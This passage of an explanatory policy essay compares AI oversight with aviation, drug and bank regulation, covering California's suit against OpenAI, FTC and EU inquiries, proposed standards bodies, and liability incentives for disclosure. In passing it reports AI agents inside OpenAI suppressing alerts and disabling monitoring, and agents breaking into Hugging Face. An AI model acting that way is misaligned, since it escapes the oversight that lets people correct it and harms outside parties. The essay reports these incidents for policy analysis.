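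Anthropic's three cases support Pusateri's point that the problem is not OpenAI's alone. But that may not help OpenAI much in court, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is easier to foresee, and the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). California still has to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and until then the complaint is one side's accusation. Outsiders may learn more from the internal documents and sworn testimony that a trial could produce, as they did in Meta's case.

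At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults. Florida sued first, and its lawsuit also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to the protections for children it had built into ChatGPT.

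The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. Some lawyers think European law exempts research and so may not cover tests like these.

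An inquiry is only weak evidence that a company did wrong, because many end without a finding of wrongdoing. But it does mean that a body with legal power is questioning the company, and giving that body false answers is much riskier than misleading the readers of a blog post.

### What overseers in other industries can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can take charge of the wreckage, demand records and decide for itself what to examine, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine its maker. Its influence comes partly from the transportation secretary's duty to reply to its recommendations. Within 90 days, the secretary must say in writing whether the department will follow a recommendation, and give reasons if it refuses. A similar rule for AI companies would have given Casper and his colleagues a written answer to each finding.

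A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it convinces the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. After approval, if the company hears of a serious side effect that the drug's label doesn't mention, it must report the effect within 15 days. If inspectors find serious violations at a factory, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it normally publishes, and can inspect the factory again before closing the case.

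Bank supervisors have examiners who work with the largest banks all year round, and they can restrict a bank's business until it improves. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing until it had fixed its management and controls. It did not lift the limit until 2025.

Supervisors also have to use their powers to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

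| Overseer | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop the activity? | Can it check the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air accident investigators | Yes | No | It tracks replies to its recommendations |
| Drug regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes, by inspecting again |
| Bank supervisors | Yes | Yes | Yes, through regular examinations |
| Outside AI evaluators | Only if the company agrees | No | Only on public products, unless the company agrees |
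| European Commission, for AI | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Yes, by testing the model |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If a false assurance earns that company €100 million, the fine will deter it only if the chance of paying the full amount is more than one in six. Losing access to the European market could cost the company far more.

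American penalties are much smaller. California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, allows a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour. This helps explain why California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on an older, more general law that lets the state seek profits and court-ordered changes.

### What a new standards body would add

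*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a government agency's supervision. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most firms can't sell securities to the public unless they belong to it.

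The proposed body would give American AI companies a common examiner, which they now lack. Its approval would be worth less if membership were voluntary, because a company that expected to fail could leave, much as a plant in Gujarat could once look for another auditor. A body that the companies run might also set standards they already meet.

Freedman and Hadfield prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would license independent organizations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. OpenAI supports the bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own, and someone must also make companies correct the faults testers find.

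*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a possible follow-up process. After a bad finding, the company would have to document what it had done and why, and send this to both the organization that checked it and the body overseeing that organization. The checker would then retest the product and look for new faults caused by the fix.

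A second test makes a large difference to how confident outsiders can be that a repair worked. Suppose the imaginary company says it has repaired a fault in its chatbot's alerts to parents. It would say so 95 percent of the time if the repair had worked and 70 percent if it hadn't, so its statement raises a reader's confidence only from 50 to 58 percent. If an independent tester who passes 90 percent of good repairs and 20 percent of bad ones then passes this one, the reader's confidence rises to 86 percent.

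Parents would also need to hear the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that companies give up any right to block publication. It warns that a clause letting a company withdraw may persuade more companies to take part, but also lets them suppress bad findings. There is a precedent for leaving out such a clause. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for an earlier report on risk and let METR publish the report without their approval.

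### Whether liability makes companies say less

California's complaint quotes OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to Boone, the state cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers for a rival that had made no disclosures could take this as a reason not to start.

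This is a serious objection to holding companies liable, and an example shows when it applies. Suppose the imaginary company discovers that its alerts to parents failed for a month. If it admits this, it will pay a $40 million fine and $10 million in compensation to families. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be found out and have to pay $200 million. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore $20 million, compared with $50 million for admitting the failure, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet.

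A government could change that choice in two ways. It could raise the cost of being caught concealing a fault to $600 million, so that staying silent has an expected cost of $60 million. Or it could waive the fine for companies that report a fault promptly, so that reporting costs them only the $10 million in compensation. Families would still receive that compensation in full.

Aviation has used the second method since the 1970s, and it combines heavy liability with a great deal of candour. An American pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines still have to compensate passengers and families after a crash. The law also keeps the safety board's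 conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can still examine the facts.

Protection for prompt reports is less likely to work by itself for AI companies than for pilots. A pilot may die in the crash that a report could have prevented, and air traffic controllers or other crew may have seen the mistake. An AI company may hold the only record of what its agents did, so it may need to face a heavy penalty for concealment as well as receive protection for prompt reports. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and audits, but only if it doesn't leave a gap in liability.

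Such a rule could protect a report about a near miss without protecting the company from claims by the people it has harmed. Hugging Face, for example, would keep any claim for its losses. OpenAI would also have had a stronger reason to make sure that what one of its teams saw in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, reached somebody who could act on it.
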